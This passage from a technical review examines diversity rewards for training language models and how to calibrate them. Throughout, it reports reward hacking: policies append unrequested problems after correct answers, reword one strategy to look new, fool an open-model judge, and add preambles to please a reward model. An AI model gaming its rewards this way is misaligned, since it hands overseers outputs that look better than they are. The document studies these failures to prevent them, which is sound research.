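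Under the formula, adding remarks to a solution can raise its reward. Suppose a correct solution has 200 4-grams, of which 60 occur in no other response, so its diversity is 0.30. Adding remarks with 300 new 4-grams raises the diversity to $360/500=0.72$. The program that checks the answer ignores the remarks, so the quality stays at 1 and the reward more than doubles.

The extra text didn't help the policy solve problems. Averaged over four competitions, its accuracy on a single attempt was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for training on correctness alone and 26.9% for Darling. In 128 attempts, it solved 54.5% of problems at least once, compared with 53.4% for training on correctness alone and 61.0% for Darling. Three of the competitions have only 30 problems each, so these averages are noisy. On the largest collection, OlympiadBench, the 4-gram policy solved 67.5% of the 675 problems at least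 once, fewer than the untrained model's 71.1%.

The difference between chat and mathematics probably arose mainly because the mathematics verifier checks only the final answer, while the chat reward model scores the whole response. But the settings differed in other ways too. In mathematics, responses could be eight times as long, and Li and colleagues switched off the penalty for drifting from the original model.

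Darling's policy solved more math problems within 128 attempts, which is useful, but this doesn't show that it found more strategies. Darling's solution classifier was trained on labels from Llama-3.3-70B, not people, and agreed with that model's labels on 89% of 200 test pairs. The labeling prompt counts two solutions as different if they share an approach but differ in crucial steps, the same loose standard that Rahman and colleagues used.

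### Distance between embeddings as a reward

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, use embeddings to reward a group of responses for spreading out. Their method, DQO (Diversity Quality Optimization), adds the following term to the sum of the quality rewards:

$$\alpha\log\det(L+I),\qquad L_{ij}=e_i\cdot e_j$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of response $y_i$, scaled to length 1, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ sets the weight of diversity. The determinant of $L$ is the squared volume that the vectors span, which is zero if two of them are identical. Adding $I$ keeps the logarithm from falling towards minus infinity in that case. Each response gets credit for how much the logarithm would drop if that response were removed.

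The term has the following values for four invented groups of four responses, with a similarity of 0 between unrelated answers:

| Four responses | $\log\det(L+I)$ |
|---|---|
| Four exact copies | 1.61 |
| Four rewordings of one answer, all with similarity 0.8 | 2.03 |
| Two unrelated answers, each given twice | 2.20 |
| Four unrelated answers | 2.77 |

A policy that starts with four copies of the same answer can gain 0.42 in reward by rewording them and 0.59 by finding a second answer. Rewording is usually easier and gains more than two thirds as much.

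Embedding rewards can still make content more varied. In a small experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model with each of three rewards, then sampled 100 responses to a prompt asking it to recommend a city and give a reason. With a reward for quality alone, the model recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York three times. With mean pairwise distance as the diversity term, it recommended New Orleans 48 times, Asheville 37 times, and Budapest or Barcelona the other 15 times. With the determinant as the diversity term, it recommended 11 cities, most often Budapest (45 times). The effective number of cities, calculated as the exponential of the entropy, was 1.1, 3.0 and 4.6 respectively.

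Chen and colleagues predicted that rewarding pairwise distance would produce a few widely separated clusters, and they see the two dominant cities as confirmation. But New Orleans and Asheville are both in the American South, so many other pairs of destinations would be farther apart. The embeddings also cover the stated reasons, which may have differed more than the cities did. Without repeated training runs, it's hard to know how much of the result depends on chance.

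Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and rewarded it for correct final answers and for diversity. The model learned to exploit the diversity reward by adding irrelevant text after a correct answer. In their example, it works out that Gretchen has 110 coins, then poses an unrelated question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5 and starts solving it. The added question changes the response's embedding without changing the correct answer.

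They tried to prevent this by multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the prompt and response embeddings, so that irrelevant text would earn less reward. The policy learned to get around this correction. Given a question about the length of Bobby's lunches and breaks, it answered correctly, then invented and solved an unrequested problem about walking Bobby's dog, which shared a name and style with the prompt.

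Chen and colleagues replaced the correctness check with a reward model that scores the whole response, and they report that the exploit doesn't occur with this reward. With the reward model, DQO solved 76.3% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt and 91.2% within ten, compared with 76.8% and 87.9% for plain GRPO. They acknowledge that needing a reward model limits the method, since much training on reasoning relies on checking answers.

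A reward model keeps quality up only while the diversity term is small enough. Chen and colleagues also tried adding $0.1I$ instead of $I$ to the matrix. For four responses, this widens the gap in diversity score between exact copies and unrelated answers from 1.16 to 5.88, much like multiplying the weight of diversity by five. On an instruction-following task, the resulting policy had the highest diversity scores of all, with distinct-4 rising from 0.69 to 0.96, but its average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

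The evidence that DQO's extra variety is semantic is also weaker than it first appears. Four of the diversity measures in the main comparisons count shared words or phrases. Chen and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge. It rated DQO more diverse on all four tasks, and people agreed with the overall preference on a sample of 18 prompts. But the judge's published comments on the instruction task praise DQO's formatting and lists. On the story task, they praise new character names and professions in stories with much the same structure, and those changes would not count as differences under NoveltyBench's rule.

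### Approach coverage after training

To find out whether diversity rewards lead a policy to use more strategies, one needs a measure that played no part in training. Lee and colleagues provided one for mathematics and applied it to DQO and to two versions of another method, DIVER. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), the paper that introduced DIVER, each correct solution gets a bonus:

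$$r(y_i)=\begin{cases}1+\beta D_i&\text{if }y_i\text{ is correct}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the textual version, $D_i$ is the average of one minus the BLEU score between $y_i$ and each other solution. In the equation version, it is the share of equations in $y_i$ that occur in no other solution. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* compares giving the bonus only for correct responses with giving it for all responses or only for wrong ones, and reports that restricting it to correct responses reduces reward hacking. The restriction stops a policy from earning the bonus with varied but incorrect responses, but the policy can still earn it by adding irrelevant text after a correct answer.

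The paper also reports that an LLM judge ranked DIVER's solutions best for 76.4% of prompts, and concludes that the metrics capture more than surface variation. However, the judge ranked the solutions by quality, and a policy could write better solutions than other policies while using the same strategy every time.

Lee and colleagues measured the variety of strategies directly. They sampled 64 solutions to each problem, and their GPT-5.2 judge sorted the correct ones by approach. Coverage is the expected number of approaches in a random sample of 16 correct solutions. If the judge sorted $M$ correct solutions into $k$ groups of sizes $n_1,\dots,n_k$, the estimate is

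$$\text{coverage}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{\binom{M-n_i}{16}}{\binom{M}{16}}\right)$$

The fraction is the probability that the sample contains no solution from group $i$. Suppose all 64 solutions are correct and fall into groups of 60, 3 and 1. The sample always includes the largest group, includes the middle one 58% of the time and the smallest 25% of the time, so coverage is 1.83. Three groups of nearly equal size would give almost exactly 3. Coverage therefore falls whether a policy abandons an approach or only uses it less often.

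They trained two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, for 100 steps on problems from MATH, with these results:

| Training | 7B | 3B | 3B, average of three runs | 3B, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.956 | 2.302 | 2.302 | 2.129 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 1.761 | 1.786 | 1.707 | 1.791 |
| DQO | 1.508 | 1.853 | 1.690 | 1.766 |
| DIVER, textual | 1.524 | 1.519 | 1.613 | 1.756 |
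| DIVER, equations | 1.573 | 1.884 | 1.753 | 1.712 |

Every trained policy covers fewer approaches than the model it started from. For the 7B model, all three diversity rewards do worse than training on correctness alone. For the 3B model, DQO and the equation version of DIVER look slightly better than plain GRPO in the first run, but the advantage is smaller than the usual variation between runs and disappears when Claude Sonnet 5 sorts the solutions.

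The 7B result is less certain than it looks in the table, because Lee and colleagues repeated the training only for the 3B model. If the 7B runs vary as much as the 3B runs did, each diversity reward trails GRPO by between one and two standard deviations. That is good evidence that these rewards didn't prevent the loss of approaches, but weaker evidence that they made it worse. Every 3B policy also solved each of the coverage problems at least 16 times in 64 attempts, so the result may not hold for harder problems.

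Meanwhile, DIVER's own scores held up. Between steps 25 and 100, its textual diversity increased, and Lee and colleagues worked out where the increase came from. Let $a$ be the share of pairs of solutions that use the same approach, and let $\mu_{\text{same}}$ and $\mu_{\text{diff}}$ be the average distances for pairs with the same approach and with different ones. With bars for averages over the two steps, the change in textual diversity is

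$$\bar a\,\Delta\mu_{\text{same}}+(1-\bar a)\,\Delta\mu_{\text{diff}}+\Delta a\,(\bar\mu_{\text{same}}-\bar\mu_{\text{diff}})$$

Only the last term reflects a change in how often the solutions share an approach. The term for growing distances within an approach accounts for 80.6% of the increase, so most of the increase required no new approach. This doesn't prove that the policy selectively reworded familiar solutions, because the term would also account for 80% if 80% of pairs shared an approach and all distances grew equally.

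The equation version gives clearer evidence. Lee and colleagues compared sets of four solutions that all use one approach with sets split evenly between two approaches. The share of distinct equations rose sharply in the single-approach sets and stayed fairly stable in the mixed ones. The policy had learned to write the same strategy with different equations, which the reward counted as new.

DIVER still improved accuracy slightly. Over three runs of the 3B model, the equation version solved 29.3% of OlympiadBench problems on a single attempt, compared with 28.4% for GRPO. So better accuracy is poor evidence that a diversity reward has broadened a policy's strategies. Training for 200 steps instead of 100 reduced coverage further for the textual version and DQO, as it did for GRPO.

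The lost approaches would have been useful. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to follow plans supplied by GPT-5.2 and took a majority vote over 16 solutions. The vote was right for 58.1% of problems when all 16 solutions followed one plan and 64.9% when they followed four. When GPT-4o-mini generated its own plans, using four instead of one raised accuracy less, from 67.4% to 69.8%.

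### An LLM judge as a reward

If word counts and embeddings reward the wrong thing, one could instead reward the number of approaches that a judge finds. Lee and colleagues tried this with the prompt from their evaluation. They replaced GPT-5.2 with an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, because calling a proprietary judge throughout training is expensive. The Qwen judge sorts the correct solutions in each group of eight attempts, and each solution gets a bonus that depends on the number $n$ of solutions that share its approach. They tested three bonuses:

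$$\frac1{\sqrt n},\qquad\sqrt{\frac{3}{n+2}},\qquad\frac1n$$

With the $1/\sqrt n$ bonus, eight solutions earn 0.35 each (2.83 in total) if they all use one approach, and 0.50 each (4.00 in total) if they split evenly between two. Eight attempts are a small sample, so the $\sqrt{3/(n+2)}$ bonus favours rare approaches less strongly. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) describes a similar reward, in which a judge groups attempts by strategy and correct solutions from small groups get more weight.

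Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with each bonus, then measured coverage with both the judge from training and GPT-5.2.

| Training | Coverage, Qwen judge | Coverage, GPT-5.2 judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.031 | 2.302 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 1.702 | 1.786 |
| Judge reward, $1/\sqrt n$ | 1.657 | 1.426 |
| Judge reward, $\sqrt{3/(n+2)}$ | 1.786 | 1.499 |
| Judge reward, $1/n$ | 1.708 | 1.492 |

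By GPT-5.2's count, training with any of the three rewards for using more approaches left the policy with fewer approaches than training on correctness alone. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than Qwen in the untrained model and after plain GRPO, but fewer after training with any of the judge rewards. With the $1/\sqrt n$ bonus, this reversal happened within the first few steps. By the end, coverage had fallen by 18% by Qwen's count and 38% by GPT-5.2's.

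Lee and colleagues conclude that the policies learned to satisfy preferences specific to the Qwen judge. The reversal supports this, because a general loss of variety should have lowered both scores. But the exploit didn't raise Qwen's score much. Qwen's coverage for the three policies is 1.66 to 1.79, close to the 1.70 it gives plain GRPO, while the variety measured by GPT-5.2 declined.

Lee and colleagues show the effect in the scores but don't identify which features of the solutions misled the judge. Surface differences such as notation, which misled the judge under early versions of the prompt, are likely candidates. The finding also comes from a single model size, as they acknowledge. Still, all three bonuses produced the same reversal, and the drop below GRPO is at least twice the standard deviation across repeated GRPO runs.

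### Why results on fixed sets did not carry over

The policy fooled Qwen, but the human agreement figures are for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Those figures don't transfer to Qwen just because it received the same prompt. They also don't guarantee that GPT-5.2 would have been reliable as a reward, because the 80 pairs in the human check came from base models that nobody had trained against a judge. The check therefore covers only the average case.

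*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists irrelevant, malformed, needlessly long and superficially different responses as ways to exploit a pure diversity reward, and adds a quality gate and penalties to block them. A paraphrase set can test only for the superficial differences. When the policy followed a question about coins with one about powers of 5, the embedding metric correctly registered a change in content. Even a metric that ignored all rewording would have rewarded the extra question.

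The update rule can also magnify errors that look harmless in a test. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If four of eight solutions are correct and there is no diversity bonus, the correct ones get $+1$ and the others $-1$. If all eight are correct and use the same approach, but slight differences in wording give four of them a bonus of 0.50 and the other four 0.54, the average is 0.52 and the standard deviation 0.02, so the update again assigns $-1$ and $+1$. The 0.04 difference in bonus then has the same effect on these values as the difference between correct and incorrect solutions. As the policy improves, more groups consist entirely of correct solutions, and in those groups the diversity score alone determines what the update reinforces.

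Li and colleagues left this division out of Darling. When they put it back, the number of different answers on NoveltyBench fell from 5.49 to 3.35, below the 3.59 they got from counting 4-grams without the division. The better metric did worse than the cruder one because of a step in the training algorithm, and tests of the metric on fixed sets don't include that step.

A test that counts a judge's correct verdicts gives equal weight to false differences and missed ones. Suppose that eight correct solutions share an approach and the judge wrongly puts one in its own group. With the $1/\sqrt n$ bonus, that solution gets 1 and the others get 0.38, so the update reinforces whatever made it look different. If one solution does use a new approach but the judge puts all eight in one group, they all get 0.35 and the bonus has no effect on the update. A judge that makes both errors equally often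 therefore trains the policy to produce false differences.

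## Calibrating a metric before it is used as a reward

A targeted literature search found no published standard protocol for testing a diversity metric before training a model on it. The procedure below combines partial protocols from several studies. Each step is either cited to its source study or marked as an inference.

1. Draw responses from the policy before training starts, using the training prompts and sampling settings. *Forty Shades of Blue* does this to set a standard of quality. Using the samples to test the diversity metric is an inference.
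2. Turn the responses into paraphrase sets, sets with varied content and corrupted sets. Tevet and Berant compared the first two kinds, and Zhang and colleagues added corrupted text in their CommonGen tests.
3. Measure how much a response's score rises when it is reworded and how much it rises when its content is new, and keep the whole distributions as well as the averages. Lee and colleagues compared such distributions for mathematical solutions.
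4. Repeat the third step with adversarial paraphrases. This is an inference from tests of similarity metrics, mainly the one by Nighojkar and Licato.
5. Set a threshold below which distance earns nothing, then choose the weight of the diversity term. *Is This Your Final Answer?* derived a similar threshold from paraphrases to filter text. Using one in a reward, and choosing the weight as described below, are inferences.
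6. Test again on fresh samples during training, with a judge that plays no part in the reward. Lee and colleagues did this with a second model. Adding a human check is an inference.

### Prompts, lengths and group size

The prompts must allow more than one good answer. Lee and colleagues searched three collections for problems with at least three approaches that Qwen3-4B could carry out. Such problems made up 48.6% of OlympiadBench and 32.9% of the MATH training set, but only 0.7% of GSM8K (nine of 1,319). Their filter also removed problems with only two approaches or very short solutions, so the GSM8K figure understates the variety available. Even so, a reward for new approaches on GSM8K would have little to reward except differences in wording. A few prompts that leave little room for different approaches make a useful control, because a high diversity score on them must come mostly from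 wording.

Responses should also be of similar length across the sets, because length affects embeddings as well as word counts. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, point out that embedding models compress a long text into a fixed-size vector, which can hide differences in content. If the paraphrases are longer than the new answers, the calibration partly measures length. Training can also change the length of a policy's responses, so it makes sense to test the metric at several lengths.

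The third step should use the exact formula that will assign the reward, including the number of responses in a group. Suppose that a group has six responses, that a rewording lies at distance $p$ from other versions of the same answer, and that different answers lie at distance $n$ from one another. The policy can write the sixth response as another version of a familiar answer, which $m$ of the other five already give, or as a new answer. If the reward uses the average distance to the others, the new answer's advantage is

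$$n-\frac{mp+(5-m)n}{5}=\frac m5\,(n-p)$$

With $n=0.40$ and $p=0.05$, the advantage is 0.35 when all five others repeat the familiar answer, but 0.07 when one of them does. If the reward uses the distance to the nearest neighbour, the advantage is 0.35 in both cases. Calibrating the metric only on isolated pairs would not reveal this difference between the two rules.

### When a new idea pays

A policy that has already found a good answer can reword it or try something new. Suppose that the reward is the quality plus $w$ times the diversity score, and that trying a new idea lowers the expected quality by $L$. The new idea earns more than the rewording if

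$$w\,(s_{\text{new}}-s_{\text{reworded}})>L$$

This condition follows from comparing the two total rewards. It depends on the gap between the scores, so a metric that scores new content highly can still fail if it scores rewording almost as highly.

Suppose the new idea's quality is 0.2 lower than the familiar answer's. If new content scores 0.40 for diversity and rewording scores 0.30, the gap is 0.10 and the weight must exceed 2. If rewording scores only 0.05, the gap is 0.35 and a weight above about 0.57 is enough. These numbers are illustrative. The table shows the total rewards if the familiar answer has a quality of 0.9, the new idea has a quality of 0.7, and an exact copy has a diversity score of zero.

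| Scores for new content and rewording | Weight | Exact copy | Reworded answer | New idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.30 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.40 and 0.30 | 3 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| 0.40 and 0.05 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.10 |

Raising the weight gives the policy a net reward for the new idea under the first metric, but it also increases the reward for rewording. At a weight of 3, a rewording earns 0.90 more than a copy, so the policy is rewarded even for rewordings that badly damage the answer.

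The corrupted sets show how far the weight can rise. Suppose nonsense has a quality of zero and a diversity score of 0.60. It earns more than the new idea at weights above 3.5, where the two rewards are equal ($0.60\times3.5=0.7+0.40\times3.5$). The first metric therefore works only with weights between 2 and 3.5, while the second works from 0.57 to 3.5. If the loss from trying a new idea were 0.35 instead of 0.2, no weight would work for the first metric. Rewording would earn the most below a weight of 3, and nonsense above it. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* describes the same difficulty with added diversity scores: too small a weight may not produce diversity, and too large a weight makes low-reward policies optimal.

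Multiplying quality by diversity removes the weight but leaves the problem of the gap. The new idea then pays if the ratio of the diversity scores exceeds the ratio of the qualities:

$$\frac{s_{\text{new}}}{s_{\text{reworded}}}>\frac{q_{\text{familiar}}}{q_{\text{new}}}$$

With qualities of 0.9 and 0.7, the required ratio is 1.29. The first metric barely meets it at 1.33, and the second easily does at 8. With qualities of 0.5 and 0.3, the required ratio rises to 1.67, so the first metric fails, and the product has no weight to adjust. The choice between adding and multiplying may matter less than the choice of metric. When Li and colleagues put quality and diversity on a common scale and added them, the policy gave 5.23 different answers per prompt on NoveltyBench, compared with 5.49 for the product. *GARDO* (2025), which trains image generators, also multiplies the two to avoid tuning a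 weight.

Paying the bonus only for correct answers makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose that a familiar approach succeeds 90% of the time and a new one 70% of the time, and that a correct solution earns $1+\beta s$. The new approach pays if

$$0.7\,(1+\beta s_{\text{new}})>0.9\,(1+\beta s_{\text{reworded}})$$

For the metric with scores of 0.40 and 0.30, $\beta$ must now exceed 20 instead of 2, because a failed attempt loses the diversity bonus as well. For the metric with scores of 0.40 and 0.05, it must exceed 0.85. The restriction makes a small gap between scores much more damaging. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, which uses this restriction, presents a theorem that its diversity reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The theorem can't protect against rewording, because two correct solutions with different diversity scores still receive different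 rewards.

The loss $L$ depends on what the policy can do, so it has to be measured on the policy itself. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to write three solutions to each problem, using either three approaches or three presentations of one approach. On problems whose alternative approaches the model could carry out, accuracy was 11.7 points higher after training on three approaches than after training on three presentations. On 30 problems whose alternatives only a stronger model had carried out, the advantage was 3.5 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. A loss averaged over all prompts can therefore hide many prompts on which new ideas don't help.

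A high rank correlation on a benchmark doesn't guarantee a large gap in scores. If the scores in the example varied by only about 0.01 around their averages, both metrics would rank practically every pair correctly and reach the maximum correlation of 0.87 in Tevet and Berant's content test, yet one would need three and a half times the weight of the other.

### Setting the threshold

Giving no reward for distances below a threshold can widen the gap between rewordings and new content. This works well if their scores rarely overlap. If they do overlap, raising the threshold rewards fewer rewordings, which reduces false novelty, but also fewer new ideas, which increases missed novelty.

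Suppose that distances average 0.30 for rewordings and 0.40 for new ideas, that both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that every distance above the threshold earns the same bonus. The last column assumes that 95% of the responses are rewordings, as they might be early in training.

| Threshold | Rewordings that earn the bonus | New ideas that don't | Share of bonuses that go to rewordings |
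|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 16% | 16% | 78% |
| 0.40 | 2% | 50% | 46% |
| 0.45 | 0.1% | 84% | 14% |

At 0.35 the two error rates are equal, but most bonuses go to rewordings because they are much more common than new ideas. A calibration set with equal numbers of both would not show this. At 0.45 most bonuses go to new ideas, but five out of six new ideas get no bonus, so the policy may rarely be rewarded for exploring.

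The threshold also has to account for a policy searching for rewordings that score high. The highest score among 50 random rewordings from this distribution would average about 0.41. A threshold at that level would reject nearly 60% of new ideas, and a policy can try far more than 50 rewordings. If the adversarial paraphrases in the fourth step score as high as most new ideas, no threshold will work and the metric needs replacing.

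Setting the threshold somewhat too high is safer than setting it too low, because rewarding false novelty does more harm in training than missing real novelty. But if the threshold is so high that almost nothing earns a bonus, the model is effectively trained only for quality, and its outputs usually become less varied.

### Quality gates and penalties

*Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026) combines several safeguards in one reward. Its method, MoDA, gives a model six numbered roles, such as "You are role 1", and compares the six responses to each prompt. The reward for response $y_i$ is

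$$r_i=\lambda_q\,r_{\text{qual}}(y_i)+\lambda_d\,g(y_i)\,\min_{j\neq i}\frac{1-\cos(e_i,e_j)}{2}+\text{penalties}$$

The gate $g$ is 1 if the response is good enough and 0 otherwise, so a poor response gets no reward for being different. Each response that passes receives its distance to the nearest neighbour as its reward. The penalties are zero or negative and cover excessive length, a language that doesn't match the prompt, and faulty formatting, including mentions of the role.

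To set the gate, the method scores five responses from the untrained model with a reward model. The threshold is

$$\tau=s_{\min}+\alpha\,(s_{\max}-\bar s)$$

Here $\bar s$ is the average of the five scores and $\alpha$ sets how strict the gate is. If the scores are 2, 4, 4, 5 and 5 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the threshold is 2.5. A response scoring 2.6 passes, although the untrained model averaged 4. The gate adapts to the prompt's difficulty, but it blocks nonsense better than it prevents a moderate loss of quality.

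The paper compares this reward with simpler ones on Qwen3-8B. Accuracy is the average over seven general benchmarks, in percent, and distance is the mean cosine distance between responses to open-ended chat prompts.

| Reward | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained, with roles in the prompt) | 62.9 | 56.6 | 0.145 |
| Quality only | 63.2 | 61.8 | 0.131 |
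| Diversity only | 61.1 | 10.7 | 0.993 |
| Quality + 1 × diversity | 67.4 | 68.0 | 0.204 |
| Quality + 10 × diversity | 64.5 | 5.7 | 0.976 |
| Quality + 100 × diversity | 61.6 | 5.4 | 0.970 |
| Full method, with gate | 73.2 | 71.6 | 0.257 |
| Full method, one role only | 69.0 | 69.9 | 0.239 |

Without the gate, weights of 10 and 100 made the responses with roles almost useless while the distance rose close to 1. With the gate, a weight of 100 did not cause this collapse. The numbered roles seem to contribute less, since a single role gave nearly the same distance. These results are strong evidence for a gate, but the exact size of the diversity gain is uncertain. The main results report the same accuracy for the full method as the ablation, 73.2%, but a different distance, 0.482. The ablation models were trained for two epochs instead of four, which could explain the difference in distance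 but makes the identical accuracy surprising.

A good paraphrase passes the gate as easily as a good new answer. With a weight of 100, a paraphrase at a cosine distance of 0.05 from its nearest neighbour gets a bonus of 2.5. The quality term is capped at $\mu$, so if $\mu$ is 1, this bonus is larger than anything the policy can gain by improving a response that has already passed the gate. Under nearest-neighbour distance, a repeated answer gets no bonus for being far from the other answers, but the bonus for rewording depends on the embedding model.

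One published example shows the kind of answers that can pass a diversity metric. When asked to name a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, Qwen3-8B answered *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. After training, it named six different books, so the content became more varied. But four of the titles were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. At least the first, a crime novel by Michael Connelly, is an odd choice for that request.

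Quality also depended on whether the model reasoned before answering. With reasoning, the distance on open-ended chat prompts reached 0.909, not far below that of the collapsed models in the table. The quality figure reported with it is accuracy on the general benchmarks without roles, so it doesn't show whether the varied answers were good. On NoveltyBench, where the quality score applies to the varied answers themselves, quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39 with reasoning but rose from 4.58 to 5.47 without it.

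The paper reports no ablation of the penalties and remarks only that quality sometimes drops without the language penalty. The weights were small, at 0.01 for length beyond 512 tokens and 0.1 for a language mismatch. A penalty enters the payoff condition like any other loss. If switching language reduces the reward by at most 0.1, an increase of just over 0.001 in the nearest-neighbour distance outweighs it. That may be why GLM-4-9B, which often answered in the wrong language, needed a much larger penalty. The paper gives its weight as 100 in one place and 10 in another.

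Penalties also work only against anticipated exploits. GLM-4-9B learned to open its answers with unnecessary preambles such as "As a model...", because the reward model gave higher scores to long responses. Removing these preambles raised its NoveltyBench quality from 2.74 to 3.30, still well below the untrained model's 4.14. A policy can change synonyms, notation or sentence structure without triggering a penalty for length, language or format.

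A penalty can keep the policy close to its starting behavior. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) tests a reward for varied named entities, such as characters and places, with a penalty for using many more or many fewer of them than a baseline model does. The penalty discourages the policy from filling a story with names, but it wouldn't stop the policy from telling the same story with the usual number of new names.

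A gate can also restrict which responses count as neighbours. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite fine-tuning data, computes diversity only among rewrites that still fit the task, and sets the bonus to zero if fewer than two do. This restriction matters most when the reward uses average distance, because one irrelevant response could otherwise raise the scores of all the good ones.

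### Testing again during training

A single calibration before training describes only the initial policy, and training changes the quantities it measured. The policy learns which rewordings score well, so the average score for rewording rises and the gap between it and the score for a new approach shrinks. Practice may also make a new approach more reliable, which lowers the loss from trying it. These changes may not cancel out.

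This objection is correct, and the experiments with an LLM judge as the reward show how quickly a calibration can become invalid. The reversal between the Qwen judge and the independent GPT-5.2 judge came within the first few steps, so checks should start early. Each check should recompute the gap on new responses from the current policy and new paraphrases of them, because the old paraphrase sets can't contain patterns the policy has only just learned.

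The choice of stopping signal also matters. Both judges' counts fell over that run, so a rule that stopped training only when the reward judge's count rose while the independent judge's count fell might never have triggered. Comparing how the two counts changed relative to each other would have revealed the problem much sooner.

The second judge needs its own validation against human labels. Claude Sonnet 5 matched GPT-5.2's overall agreement with Lee and colleagues' labels, but it disagreed with them on seven of the 64 clear pairs, while GPT-5.2 disagreed on two. Two judges can also make the same mistake, so people should read the pairs with the highest diversity rewards. Checking a separate random sample of 100 pairs would estimate the overall error rate to within about ten percentage points.

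Such checks are affordable. Lee and colleagues paid about $110 to build their problem set with GPT-5.2 and about $7 to sort up to 64 solutions to each of 150 problems for one policy. Ten checks during a run would cost about $70. Judging all 102,400 attempts in one of their 100-step runs at the same rate would cost roughly $75, so a small experiment could also afford to use a strong judge in the reward. But they used batch processing, which returns results after a delay, and a training step can't finish until its rewards arrive. Larger runs, repeated seeds and each new version of the reward would also add to the cost.

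A local judge avoids the delay but needs hardware and time. With 128 problems per step, 100 steps require up to 12,800 grouping decisions. Lee and colleagues allowed their Qwen judge 2,048 tokens of reasoning for each decision, or as many as 26 million tokens in all. A classifier that compares every pair among eight responses would make up to 358,400 comparisons. Embeddings require only one vector per response and so take much less computation, which is one reason to keep using them despite their errors.

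If a check finds that the gap has closed, researchers can raise the threshold, change the metric or stop training. If they change the metric partway through training, the policy may learn to exploit the new one too. Lee and colleagues leave open how to design a diversity reward that stays accurate under optimisation. Repeatedly choosing the run with the best independent score also optimises for that score, though more weakly than using it as a reward. Evaluating the final model against human judgements that nobody used to choose the metric, the weight or the checkpoint would avoid this.
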